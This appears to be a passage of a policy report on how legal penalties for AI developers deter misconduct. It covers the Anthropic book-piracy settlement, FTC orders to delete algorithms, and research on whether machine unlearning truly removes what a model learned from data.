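When Anthropic signed the settlement, the payment equaled four and a half months of its revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, the company took in that amount in about eight days. But neither revenue nor valuation measures what Anthropic gained from the pirated books. To take away that gain, a court would have to ask what the company would have done if it hadn't pirated them.

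The developer might otherwise have bought licences. In late 2024, the publisher HarperCollins agreed to let a technology company train on some of its books for three years at $5,000 a title, split evenly with the author. At that price, licences for 482,460 works would have cost about $2.4 billion. The settlement would then be less than the developer saved, and a penalty that small would not deter a developer even if enforcement were certain.

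But if Alsup was right about fair use, Anthropic could have bought the books, scanned them and trained on them without a licence. Suppose that costs $20 a book. Seven million books would cost $140 million, and the settlement would be more than ten times the saving. A developer would then be deferred if it thought its chance of having to pay was above roughly 9%, or a higher threshold if the months saved by not scanning are counted. Whether $1.5 billion is too small to deter or quite severe therefore depends on the fair use question, which higher courts have not settled.

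### How long penalties take

According to Publishers Weekly, Anthropic downloaded books from LibGen in June 2021 and from PiLiMi in July 2022, so final approval came 61 months after the first download and 48 months after the second. The company was founded in 2021, so it went nearly its whole existence without paying for the first download.

The case against Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition database by scraping billions of images from sites such as Facebook, took about as long. The New York Times reported the scraping in January 2020. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a court order from May 2025 in the case that ended in a $50 million settlement. The order came 64 months after the report, and longer after the scraping itself. Two cases are too few to generalize from, and both ended in settlements. A developer that went to trial and appealed would presumably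 take longer to pay. California sued OpenAI only four months after the attack on Hugging Face, but that filing only started the case.

Developers replace models much faster. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and replaced it in ChatGPT 25 months later, in April 2025, though developers could still buy access to it. A model usually stops being the best one available long before it is replaced. Mowshowitz mentions customers' dislike of three versions of Anthropic's Opus model (4.7, 4.8 and 5) when explaining the company's weak third quarter of 2026, and by late September it had already launched Opus 5.5. In the 61 months Bartz took, a developer could build a model, sell it for two years, use it to improve its successors and withdraw it before final judgment.

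A late payment also costs the developer less. If the developer can earn 15% a year on its money, $1.5 billion paid five years after the violation is equivalent to about $0.75 billion paid at the time. Anthropic is paying in instalments, which AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* lists as $300 million in October 2025, $300 million after final approval, and $450 million in each of September 2026 and September 2027. Discounted to June 2021 and ignoring any interest, the instalments total about $0.71 billion. In the example where lawful copies would have cost $140 million, the chance of having to pay must then be 20%, rather than 9%, to deter the violation.

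The present value of a delayed penalty depends heavily on the discount rate. At 5% a year, $1.5 billion paid after five years is worth $1.18 billion, and at 30% it is worth $0.40 billion. Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold between December 2025 and November 2026, so a fast-growing laboratory might reasonably regard 15% as low. To offset the delay, a court has to add interest at the developer's own rate of return. At 15%, the $16 billion fine from the earlier example becomes $32 billion if it comes five years late.

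Delay can increase a developer's fine when the fine depends on turnover. For a violation in 2025, the maximum EU fine for Anthropic is $138 million if the Commission acts in 2026 and at least $993 million if it acts in 2027. No plausible discount rate would cancel an increase of at least sevenfold in one year. SB 53's $1 million maximum does not rise as the company grows. If a company's sales collapse, delay reduces the maximum EU fine instead. A regulator that waits for a larger fine also leaves the violation in place for longer.

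### Have penalties changed what companies do?

The evidence on AI developers is thin, partly because so few have paid anything, but the Bartz case provides some. Alsup found that legal concerns made Anthropic less keen to train on pirated books, and in 2024 it began buying and scanning print books in bulk. It did this before the lawsuit, so the prospect of liability seems to have changed its conduct even though no court had yet penalised an AI company on a similar scale. But Anthropic kept the pirated files, so it still had them available while avoiding some of the risk of using them in its products.

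Licensing deals suggest that the threat of liability may influence AI developers, but they are hard to interpret. OpenAI signed agreements with the Associated Press in July 2023 and with the publisher Axel Springer that December, shortly before The New York Times sued it. Several other copyright suits against AI companies were already under way. A developer might sign such a deal because it fears a judgment, but it might also want a steady supply of new articles that it can't reliably scrape. Nobody can observe how many deals the same companies would have signed without the suits.

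Clearview's experience is less encouraging for deterrence. Curl and Rozenshtein report that US police had run nearly a million searches on its system by 2023, three years after the scraping became public and with the litigation still under way. The threat of liability evidently did not stop the company from selling access to its database. It may have deterred other companies from building similar databases, but we can't tell from a single case.

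A better-designed study comes from data-protection law, though it doesn't cover AI developers specifically. In May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) introduced fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used (*Privacy and Market Concentration*, 2023). In the week after the rules took effect, websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. By the end of 2018 the overall drop had disappeared, but an effect remained for advertising vendors, the group that regulators examined most closely. We would expect this if companies respond to the likelihood of a fine as well as to its maximum. The study measures the effect of a new law with potential fines, not the effect of a particular fine on the company that paid it.

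Research on repeat offenders has a similar gap. In a 2021 speech, Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said that 10% to 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. The earlier penalties did not stop those companies from offending again. But they are often huge businesses with many chances to offend, and the figure doesn't show how often they would have offended without the first penalty. It also excludes companies that never offended because they feared being penalized.

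### Penalties that could ruin a developer

Some people worry instead that penalties could be too large. At the maximum rate, Anthropic's statutory damages would have been $72.4 billion, more than three times the $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments that Almazora reports for the end of 2025. If all 7 million downloads had qualified, the total would have been $5.25 billion at the usual minimum and $1.05 trillion at the maximum. The totals are this large because the law sets damages per work, which was designed for cases involving a single song or novel, and a training set can contain millions of works.

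A developer that wilfully copies seven registered books can owe $1.05 million, more than the highest penalty for one violation of SB 53. The copyright figure comes from a much older law that was not written for AI, so the difference does not mean lawmakers consider copying seven books worse than violating a safety framework.

The main danger is that large penalties will deter lawful work. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that a planned use of 482,460 books is fair use, and the project is worth $1 billion. At the maximum rate for wilful infringement, a 5% chance of paying $72.4 billion is an expected loss of $3.6 billion, so the developer gives up a project that is very probably lawful. At the usual minimum, the expected loss is only $18 million, and the project goes ahead. The decision depends on where in that range the developer expects a court to set damages. A developer that believes in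 good faith that it is obeying the law has a decent argument against the wilful rate, but while judges disagree about fair use, it can't be certain they will accept the argument.

Courts have some ways to limit extreme damages. The order approving the Bartz settlement cites earlier judges' concern that enormous statutory damages for a large class could violate the defendant's right to due process. A court might therefore have cut a multibillion-dollar verdict, which was one reason the judge gave for thinking $1.5 billion was fair to the authors. This uncertainty put pressure on both sides, because a verdict could have exceeded what Anthropic had, and an appeals court could then have taken away most of the authors' award.

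Anthropic survived the payment easily because it had investors willing to supply tens of billions of dollars. A start-up with $50 million in the bank could not have paid even the usual minimum in statutory damages, which would have been $362 million for the same books. If small developers avoid lawful uses because the law is uncertain, while large ones treat a settlement as a cost of doing business, high statutory damages will mostly deter the companies with the least to gain.

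## What have regulators ordered developers to delete?

A fine leaves the developer's model in place, but since 2019 the FTC has sometimes made companies destroy their models along with the data used to build them. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, the law scholar Christina Lee (2025) counts the order against Cambridge Analytica and at least nine later settlements. These orders look like the remedy that Utsunomiya and colleagues want, since they cover the model itself, but most of the companies had little to lose by the time the order came.

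### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica sold voter profiling to political campaigns. *Opinion of the Commission*, by Commissioner Noah Phillips, describes how the company got its data. In 2014, it and an affiliate paid for a Facebook survey app run by Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher. The app asked people personality questions and then requested access to their Facebook data. Half of them refused at first, so the app began promising not to download their names or other identifying information. It still collected their Facebook user IDs, which link directly to their profiles.

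Between 250,000 and 270,000 people in the US used the app. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect data about their friends, another 50 to 65 million people. Kogan used the survey answers to train an algorithm that predicted someone's personality from the public pages they had "liked". He could then score the friends, who had not taken the survey, and match the scores with voter records. The project cost just over half a million dollars.

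The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 gave Cambridge Analytica ten days to delete the data and any work product that came from it "in whole or in part", including "any algorithms or equations", and to swear that it had done so. The order also permanently barred the company from "receiving any benefit" from the data or from information derived from it, which is about as close as an order can come to forbidding a retained gain. But Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy 18 months earlier and never answered the complaint, so it had no business left in which to use the algorithm. The order did not include a fine.

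After newspapers reported on the project in December 2015, Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete the data, and Kogan and the affiliate certified that they had. But Phillips found that individuals or other entities still held the data, models based on it, or both. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, accepted separate orders to destroy what they had, including algorithms. The FTC also ordered the company to name everyone it had shared the data with, but that order could not force unconnected holders to delete their copies.

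Unlike the bankrupt company that had to delete its algorithms, Facebook kept its own. It paid a record $5 billion fine in 2019 for violating an earlier FTC order on privacy, but the FTC did not make it give up algorithms derived from deceptively obtained data, as Harvard's JOLT Digest points out.

### Everalbum and "in whole or in part"

Everalbum, which trained face recognition on its users' pictures, was still in business when the FTC acted against it. In 2017 its app, Ever, had introduced a face-recognition feature that was on by default. Until April 2019 most users could not turn it off, although the company's website implied that they had a choice.

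Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021, Everalbum had 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from users of its Ever app. Everalbum paid nothing and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. A company executive had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The FTC could ask for further reports and interview staff, but the order did not provide for an outside expert to inspect the company's computers.

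The phrase "in whole or in part" makes these orders severe. Suppose a company trains a model on ten million photos and obtained 10,000 of them, or 0.1%, unlawfully. The company has to delete the whole model, even though it might work just as well without those photos. The FTC only has to show that the company used them, not how much they contributed. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule and doubts that it makes sense for models trained on enormous datasets. Courts would have to address that problem if a developer contested such an order.

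The Everalbum order was stricter about models than about data. The company could keep a user's face embedding, a numerical description of the face, if the user consented within the 90 days. The order made no such exception for models, so Everalbum had to delete a model even if every user whose photos were used to develop it later consented.

The wording also limited what Everalbum had to delete. The company could keep any model it had built without Ever users' photos, and it kept whatever its engineers had learned. It could train a replacement on other people's photos, or on its users' photos if it told them the purpose and they expressly agreed. Everalbum, which already did business as Paravision, therefore lost particular models but kept its place in the face-recognition market. It had to keep records of its revenue for the FTC but did not have to give up any of that revenue.

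A small difference in wording between the first two orders could matter for distillation. The Cambridge Analytica order covered anything that "originated" from the data, which would naturally include a second model trained on the first one's output. The Everalbum order covered models developed "using" the biometric information. A company could argue that training a model only on another model's output does not use the photos. The FTC could reply that it uses them indirectly, and neither case settled the question.

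### The later orders

The FTC used similar wording against companies in different businesses. Kurbo, a weight-tracking service owned by WW (formerly Weight Watchers), allegedly collected information from children as young as eight without their parents' verified consent. Ring, which makes home cameras, allegedly let hundreds of employees and contractors watch customers' videos, including some from bedrooms and bathrooms. The table gives the year of each final order.

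| Company | Alleged conduct | What it had to delete | Payment | What it still had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WW/Kurbo, 2022 | Collected children's data without parental consent | Children's data lacking consent, and models built with children's data | $1.5 million | Its main weight-loss business |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Used pupils' data without parental consent | Improperly collected data, and models built with it | $6 million, suspended because it could not pay | Little in the US, where it had already closed its service |
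| Ring, 2023 | Gave staff open access to private videos | Recordings from before March 2018, and models built with them | $5.8 million | Its camera business and later recordings |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Used face recognition carelessly against shoppers | Photos and videos from the system, and models derived from them | None | Its shops, but no face recognition for five years |
| Avast, 2024 | Sold customers' browsing histories | Browsing data, and algorithms derived from it | $16.5 million | Its antivirus business |
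| X-Mode, 2024 | Sold sensitive location data | Old location data and products made from it, with exceptions | None | Its location-data business, under new limits |

Two more location-data brokers, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, accepted orders in January 2025 that limited sales of sensitive location data. Gravy Analytics also had to delete its historical location data and the products it had developed from that data.

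Losing a model mattered little to most of these companies. Edmodo had left the US market, and Avast's subsidiary that sold the browsing data had closed in 2020. Rite Aid was a pharmacy chain that bought its face-recognition system from vendors and may never have built a model. Ring's order came more than five years after the cut-off date for the recordings. Everalbum seems to be the only company on the list that was still operating and whose main product was the kind of model it had to delete. The orders are therefore weak evidence about whether the threat of deletion deters a company that depends on its models.

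On May 31, 2023, the FTC announced actions over two Amazon businesses, Ring and the voice assistant Alexa, but only the Ring order was meant to remove what the company had already built. In the Alexa case, the government alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings for years and undermined parents' requests to delete them. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, delete certain recordings and stop using them for training, but it did not have to delete its existing speech models. The order could prevent further gains from the recordings, but if they had already made Alexa better at understanding children, Amazon kept that improvement.

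### OkCupid and Clarifai

In the next case, one company broke its promise and another built the models. Clarifai makes face-recognition systems that can identify people and estimate their age, race and sex. The founders of the dating site OkCupid had invested in it. In September 2014, Clarifai's chief executive, Matthew Zeiler, emailed one of them to ask for photos, according to the *Federal Trade Commission's Complaint*. Zeiler had realised that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data", according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026).

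OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million users' photos, together with location and demographic data, without a formal agreement or any limits on how Clarifai could use the photos. OkCupid did not tell the users or let them opt out, although its privacy policy promised not to share their data with companies like Clarifai. The FTC also alleged that OkCupid and its owner, Match Group, had taken extensive steps since 2014 to conceal the sharing, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Enforcement Alert* (2026).

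The FTC opened an investigation after The New York Times reported on the photos in 2019. On March 30, 2026, the FTC announced a settlement that prohibits OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data and what their privacy controls do. The companies paid no fine. The settlement did not require anyone to delete photos or models, and Lindsey Tonsager, a privacy lawyer, lists only prohibitions on misrepresentation among its terms. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

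Clarifai said it had deleted them anyway. On April 7, it certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos. On April 16, it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had not shared the data with anyone else. Trahan called this "a step in the right direction" but thought the FTC should never have settled for less.

By then, more than eleven years had passed since the email. Face recognition improved greatly in that time, so a model from 2015 was probably worth little by 2026, and deleting it would have done the company little harm. Clarifai did not disclose how long it had used the models, and it would have had years to use what it learned from the photos in later products. In its statement, Clarifai addressed models trained on the data, but not any later models that may have benefited from them indirectly. The public has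 only the company's word for the deletion, and in the Cambridge Analytica case, similar certificates did not mean that all the copies were gone.

In the Rite Aid case, the FTC made the company tell everyone who had received the photos to delete them and any models derived from them. A similar clause would have made OkCupid ask Clarifai to do the same. Lee notes that it is unclear what would happen if the recipient refused, because it is not a party to the settlement. Still, even a request in 2019 would have come seven years sooner.

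### Can the FTC order deletion if a company refuses?

The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices and lets the Commission order a company to stop them. The Supreme Court has allowed these orders to cover more than the exact practice, so that the company can't switch to a similar one, but the relief must be reasonably tailored to the violation. Phillips relied on this power in the Cambridge Analytica case, but he did not explain why it extended to algorithms, and no opposing lawyer asked him to. The later orders in Lee's survey all came from settlements, and she mentions that some commentators doubt whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that did not agree to it.

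The FTC's power to take money is limited too. It can't impose a civil penalty for most first violations of the Act's general ban on deception, which is why OkCupid paid nothing. It can seek penalties when a company violates an existing order, as Facebook did, or a more specific law such as the children's privacy statute that applied to Kurbo. The FTC also used to ask federal courts to make companies give up their profits under Section 13(b) of the Act, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the section does not authorise this.

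A developer that deceives users to obtain training data, and has no earlier order against it, may therefore face neither a fine nor disgorgement from the FTC. Both the fine and the recovered share of the gain in the deterrence formula would then be zero, so the federal penalty would depend almost entirely on deletion of the model. States or users could still bring claims.

Wilf-Townsend thinks deletion orders are still available after *AMG*, as Margot Kaminski explains in a review for the law journal Jotwell. The Court objected to orders for money to redress past conduct, whereas a deletion order governs what a company does from now on and does not require a payment. Courts could therefore treat it as an ordinary injunction.

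FTC officials themselves compared deletion with disgorgement, which counts against Wilf-Townsend's argument. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) reports that Rebecca Slaughter, then the acting chair, defended the Everalbum order by saying that the agency routinely obtained disgorgement of money and could apply the same principle to privacy cases. A company fighting deletion would surely quote her. Wilf-Townsend's argument seems strongest when the model is still in use and reveals personal information, because deleting it then prevents further harm. It is weaker if the model does no continuing harm and the only reason to delete it is to take away a past gain.

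Kaminski suspects that the commissioners who promoted deletion were trying to replace the powers the agency had lost in *AMG*. The timing partly supports this. The FTC used deletion more often after the ruling, but the agency had already ordered deletion against Cambridge Analytica and negotiated the Everalbum settlement before it.

### The present Commission

The FTC has since become less interested in ordering deletion. On the day it announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that people see deletion of data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". He said all options remained available, but a remedy had to solve the problem. Hughes and Whitford (2026) note in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion either. Meador also said the agency would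 issue guidance rather than use settlements to regulate privacy proactively.

His view carries a lot of weight because he was one of only two commissioners in August 2026. The other was the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and three seats were vacant, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026). Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the agency's consumer-protection bureau, argued in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026) that privacy, unlike price, is "often a secondary characteristic" of a product. If so, false statements about privacy may matter less to customers' decisions. A statement has to matter to customers before it counts as deceptive, so Mufarrige's view could reduce the number of cases in which deletion comes up.

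The FTC has also reconsidered older AI cases. In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to review actions taken under his predecessor's AI policy (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). That December, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews (Mondaq, *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*). Rytr had agreed to stop offering the review tool, not to delete a model, but the reversal shows that an AI company can wait for a new Commission and have its obligations lifted.

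The FTC still has its legal powers, and a later Commission could go back to ordering deletion. But a developer deciding today whether to misuse data would reasonably think an FTC deletion order much less likely than in 2024.

### Unlawful data and harmful use

Regulators issued most of these orders because of how a company obtained its data. Some lawyers and regulators would also order developers to delete lawfully trained models because of what the models do. Lee argues that these are separate remedies with the same result. Deleting a model built on unlawfully obtained data resembles disgorgement, because it takes away what the violation produced. Deleting a harmful model is more like recalling a dangerous product, which does not depend on whether the manufacturer broke a rule.

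The FTC's complaint against Rite Aid was about how the company used face recognition, but the deletion order covered models derived from the photos it had collected. Rite Aid used the system to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that it had not tested the system's accuracy or trained its staff properly. The system matched a Black woman to an entry describing "a white lady with blonde hair", and an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after another false match. The model behind the false matches came from outside vendors, and the order did not require anyone to delete it unless it had also learned from Rite Aid's photos.

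Lee thinks deletion for harmful use makes sense in some cases. Amazon developed a tool to screen job applications, but it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Engineers could correct for particular words, but they could not be sure the tool wouldn't find other ways to discriminate. The tool had only one purpose, and Amazon abandoned it.

One of her two main objections to using the remedy more widely is that people, rather than the model, may cause the harm. Rite Aid put its cameras disproportionately in areas where white people were not the largest group, and some employees did more than the system recommended. A perfectly accurate model would not have prevented either, so an order about the company's conduct would address the problem more directly.

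The other objection is that deleting a model with many uses also ends the harmless ones. A large language model might discriminate when an employer uses it to screen applicants but work well when someone else uses it to summarise emails. Product recalls are more flexible, since a manufacturer may only have to add a warning or make a repair, and regulators usually remove a product from sale only when milder measures would fail. Lee thinks a ban on the harmful use would often be enough.

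These objections are persuasive for an application like hiring, where someone can identify the harmful use and stop it. They are less convincing when the harm comes from an ability that any user could exploit, because banning one use does not remove the ability. Lee accepts that deletion may be justified if the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great, but her survey found no successful order based purely on a model's harmful use.

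### Other regulators, and large language models

In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that estimated how likely a customer was to have too little money in their account. Alipay had built the model using data on about 40 million KakaoPay users, which the regulator found KakaoPay and Apple Pay had shared without proper consent. It also fined KakaoPay and Apple Pay. The case resembles OkCupid's, but the Korean regulator, unlike the FTC, acted against the company that held the model as well as those that shared the data.

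European regulators may have similar powers. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, issued Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. The Board considers that a national authority may, depending on the circumstances, order a developer to erase a model built by unlawfully processing personal data. The opinion is guidance and does not order any developer to erase a model.

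The EU's AI Act also lets authorities require the withdrawal or recall of AI systems that break its rules. A withdrawal or recall mainly stops people from using a system, though some commentators read the Act as giving authorities the power to have models destroyed. A developer could comply and still have the weights. It would lose sales in Europe but would still be free to study the model or use it to train another.

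Texas sued Meta in 2022 over face recognition and asked a court to order the destruction of any algorithm trained on unlawfully captured biometric data. Meta settled for $1.4 billion, far more than any company in the FTC table paid, but the settlement did not require it to delete any models.

No regulator appears to have ordered a developer to delete a large language model. Lee's survey, which runs to March 2025, includes no order against a language model. The models in these cases recognised faces, predicted personalities or scored customers. Italy's privacy authority came closer than most in March 2023, when it temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month, but OpenAI kept the model and restored the service after making changes.

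The FTC's usual wording, as in the Kurbo order, would cover an entire language model even if messages unlawfully collected from children made up only a small part of its training data. WW could give up Kurbo's models and still sell weight-loss programmes, but a developer that earned most of its revenue from one language model would have a strong reason to refuse a settlement and make the FTC defend its powers in court.

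## Does deleting a model remove the benefit?

A developer facing an order like the FTC's could instead propose keeping the model and removing only what the unlawful data contributed, which researchers call machine unlearning. In its strict form, unlearning must produce a model that the developer could just as well have obtained by training without that data.

Training involves chance, because the weights start at random values and the examples arrive in random order. The same data therefore produces a slightly different model each time, and the definition has to compare probabilities. As Yoon, Jun and No (2026) explain in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, exact unlearning means that every possible model is as likely to come out of the unlearning procedure as out of retraining without the data. Approximate unlearning allows a small gap. In one common version, for any set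 R of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in R) + δ,

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

This target suits the question of deterrence because the gain from a violation is also measured against what would have happened if the developer had followed the rule. Weights that meet the target contain none of that gain, though the developer may still have it elsewhere.

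### Four ways to take data out of a model

Suppose a training run cost $500 million, and a court later finds that part of the data was unlawful. The developer can always retrain without that part, which meets the definition of disgorgement exactly but costs another $500 million at the original prices. Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2023), researchers at Amazon's cloud division, write in *AI Model Disgorgement* that a retrained model can also behave differently enough to disrupt the systems that depend on it.

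Retraining a model without certain data does not necessarily remove the abilities that the data helped to teach. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that has learned to recognise shapes. If the developer retrains it without two of the circles and one star, it still recognises circles, because plenty of others remain in the data. It no longer recognises the missing star, because few other stars remain. Similarly, a developer that replaces unlicensed news articles with licensed ones may end up with a model that writes news equally well. In that case, the violation did little to improve the model, and the developer mostly saved fees and time. If the law forbids an ability, however, the developer has to find and remove everything that teaches it.

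A cheaper option, suggested by Utsunomiya and colleagues, is to return to the last checkpoint saved before the contested source entered training and continue from there on lawful data. Checkpoints are copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during training. If the source entered 80% of the way through the run, repeating the rest costs about $100 million. This guarantees that the source's influence is gone as firmly as full retraining does, provided the developer's records of when each source entered are correct. But if the developer mixed the source into the data from the start, the last clean checkpoint is the untrained network, and the developer has to repeat the whole run.

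Developers can also prepare for deletion by training a model in separable parts. A method called SISA splits the data at random into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 equal shards, this retraining costs $25 million instead of $500 million. In image-classification tests that Achille and colleagues describe, methods of this kind cut the cost of removing an example to as little as 0.3% of full retraining, but the models made more errors than one trained on all the data.

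The savings disappear quickly if the unlawful data is scattered across shards. Ten documents placed at random would affect about eight of the 20 shards on average, and 100 would affect nearly all of them. A developer can avoid this by keeping each supplier's data in its own shard and dropping that shard if the licence fails, but a model trained on such uniform data tends to be weak. According to the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), these methods generally fail for today's language models, where even partial retraining is too expensive.

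Separable training would also make a deletion order less of a threat. If a developer can remove a shard at almost no cost, it loses only what that shard's data contributed, which is at most what the developer gained from using the data.

A related precaution, differential privacy, adds noise during training so that any single example has a negligible effect on the model. The guarantee is mathematical, but it weakens as the amount of data to remove grows. A parameter, ε, limits how much including the data can change the probability of any training outcome. If ε is 0.1 for one document, it is 10 for a hundred, which allows the probability to differ by a factor of about 22,000. Achille and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody had tested the technique on models with hundreds of billions of weights.

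Approximate unlearning is by far the cheapest option for a developer that made no preparations. The developer trains the finished model a little further, usually to make the unwanted answers less likely or to scramble the internal activity that produces them, and uses other examples to preserve the rest of the model's behavior. The developer may need to label less than 0.01% of the original training data. But no method can prove that the data's influence is gone from a large neural network, so the evidence that approximate unlearning works comes from experiments.

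### Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

One experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearning under ideal conditions. The researchers trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned the language much faster than the English-only model, because matching outputs had hidden its knowledge of Korean without removing it from the weights. They found the same pattern with multiplication and division.

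Real unlearning methods do not start with a model that never learned the information, so they cannot imitate one. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods on a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors. The researchers tried to remove the facts about two of them and measured how closely the result resembled a model that had never learned those facts. Several methods scored above 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet questions designed to draw the information out still succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the original model before unlearning.

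An AI judge identified the leaks, and a human check matched its decisions in only seven of ten cases, so the exact rates are uncertain. The comparison with the original model is more reliable because the same judge scored both. Ordinary questions in seven other languages drew out the information only 2.95% of the time, so unlearning had some effect when people weren't trying to get around it.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to detect whether a text came from the supposedly removed data. The classifier could still identify such texts after every major unlearning method they tried. Recognising a text is easier than reconstructing it, but models that retained more of this information were more vulnerable to known reconstruction attacks.

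Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured how much 12 unlearning methods changed the sensitivity of a model's weights to particular texts, using four models with 3 to 32 billion weights. On one 8-billion-weight model, three methods changed this sensitivity by less than 0.1% for the hazardous material they were supposed to remove. A fourth changed it by 7% for that material, but also by 6% for related, harmless material. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that a large change does not prove removal either. But methods with similar scores on ordinary tests had changed the model in very different ways.

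Even successful removal may not last. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that later training on harmless data tends to bring the removed content back, which ideally would not happen in a model retrained without that content. According to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), a model can also often work out a missing fact from related facts that remain. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls true forgetting in large language models an open challenge.

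Lee and colleagues found a more robust way to remove an ability. They trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate an unlearned model, and the new network took much longer to relearn the ability. A variant that damages the old weights with noise and then repairs them matched full retraining with 60% to 80% of the computing. If that ratio held for models thousands of times larger than theirs, removing an ability from a model that cost $500 million to train would cost $300 million to $400 million.

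These tests mostly check whether a model still contains particular facts. A court trying to take away a developer's gain would care more about general skills. Yoon, Jun and No give the example of a developer that trains its model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission, which makes the model better at mathematics in general. The developer could then block every problem in the unlawful dataset, pass a test for forgetting and keep the improvement. The strict definition requires removing the improvement too, unless the lawful data would have produced it anyway.

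The same researchers agree that blocking a model's answers is often enough when the harm comes from people seeing private or copyrighted text. Unlearning could therefore protect the victims reasonably well in ordinary use and still leave the developer with nearly all of its gain.

### Where the gain goes outside the model

Destroying the whole model avoids the problem of hidden knowledge, but by then the developer may have moved much of the gain elsewhere, most easily through distillation. The experiments with Korean show that a new network can acquire the abilities a model displays without receiving any of its weights. This is useful for safety when the developer has first suppressed the dangerous abilities, but it also helps a developer keep a model's lawful-looking skills after a court orders the original destroyed.

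Synthetic data works in a similar way. Achille and colleagues describe a "clean room", in which a model trained on the original data generates examples that are deliberately unlike that data, and the developer trains a second model only on those examples. This worked badly for images in 2023, when a flower classifier trained on synthetic pictures was right 52% of the time, compared with 96% for one trained on the real pictures. Language models have since made the method far more practical, as the success of distillation shows.

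Customers can hold part of the gain too. A developer that offers its model only through its own servers controls every copy. If customers run the model on their own machines, the developer can ask for the copies back but may be unable to check whether customers kept any. Customers may also have trained their own models on the model's answers, and the developer could buy or license those models.

Published weights are even harder to withdraw. In 2024, Microsoft released its WizardLM 2 model, then took it down because the company had skipped a test for toxic output. By then people had downloaded and reshared the model, and its open-source licence did not let Microsoft revoke their rights (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024). *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* proposes licences that a developer could revoke in good faith after giving users time to switch, but concedes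 that the revocation would probably not reach every user. A developer under a deletion order could also learn from versions of its model that other people had improved.

Deleting a model by any method leaves the developer with what its staff learned and the chips it bought with the model's revenue. The developer can use those chips to train a replacement.

### Presuming that derived models are tainted

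To stop developers from laundering a gain through distillation, Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, propose a new rule of evidence for copyright cases. They adapt it from US criminal procedure, in which courts exclude evidence that police obtained through an illegal search, the "fruit of the poisonous tree". It would work as follows:

- A court finds that a developer trained a model by copying works unlawfully and that fair use does not excuse the copying.
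- A copyright owner makes an initial showing that a later model is "principally derived" from that one. Starting from its weights, merging with it or distilling it would count. So would relying on its synthetic output for a material part of the training data.
- The court then presumes that the later model is tainted, and its developer has to prove otherwise.
- The developer can show that the later model has an independent, lawful origin, or that it removed the taint by rebuilding the model or by unlearning that an independent audit confirms.

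The argument for shifting the burden of proof to the developer is that only the developer has the training records. US patent law has a similar rule for products that a competitor may have made by a patented process out of the patent holder's view. If the developer fails to meet the burden, the court can choose from several remedies, the most extreme of which is destroying the model.

The initial showing is the weak point, because the copyright owner needs evidence that a later model descends from the deleted one before the developer has to explain anything. Similar answers prove little, since models trained on the same public web pages often produce them anyway. A court can order the developer to hand over records, but a developer that expects a dispute has a reason to keep poor ones. Mukherjee and Chang suggest penalties for failing to preserve records once a lawsuit is foreseeable, but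 that may not happen until years after training.

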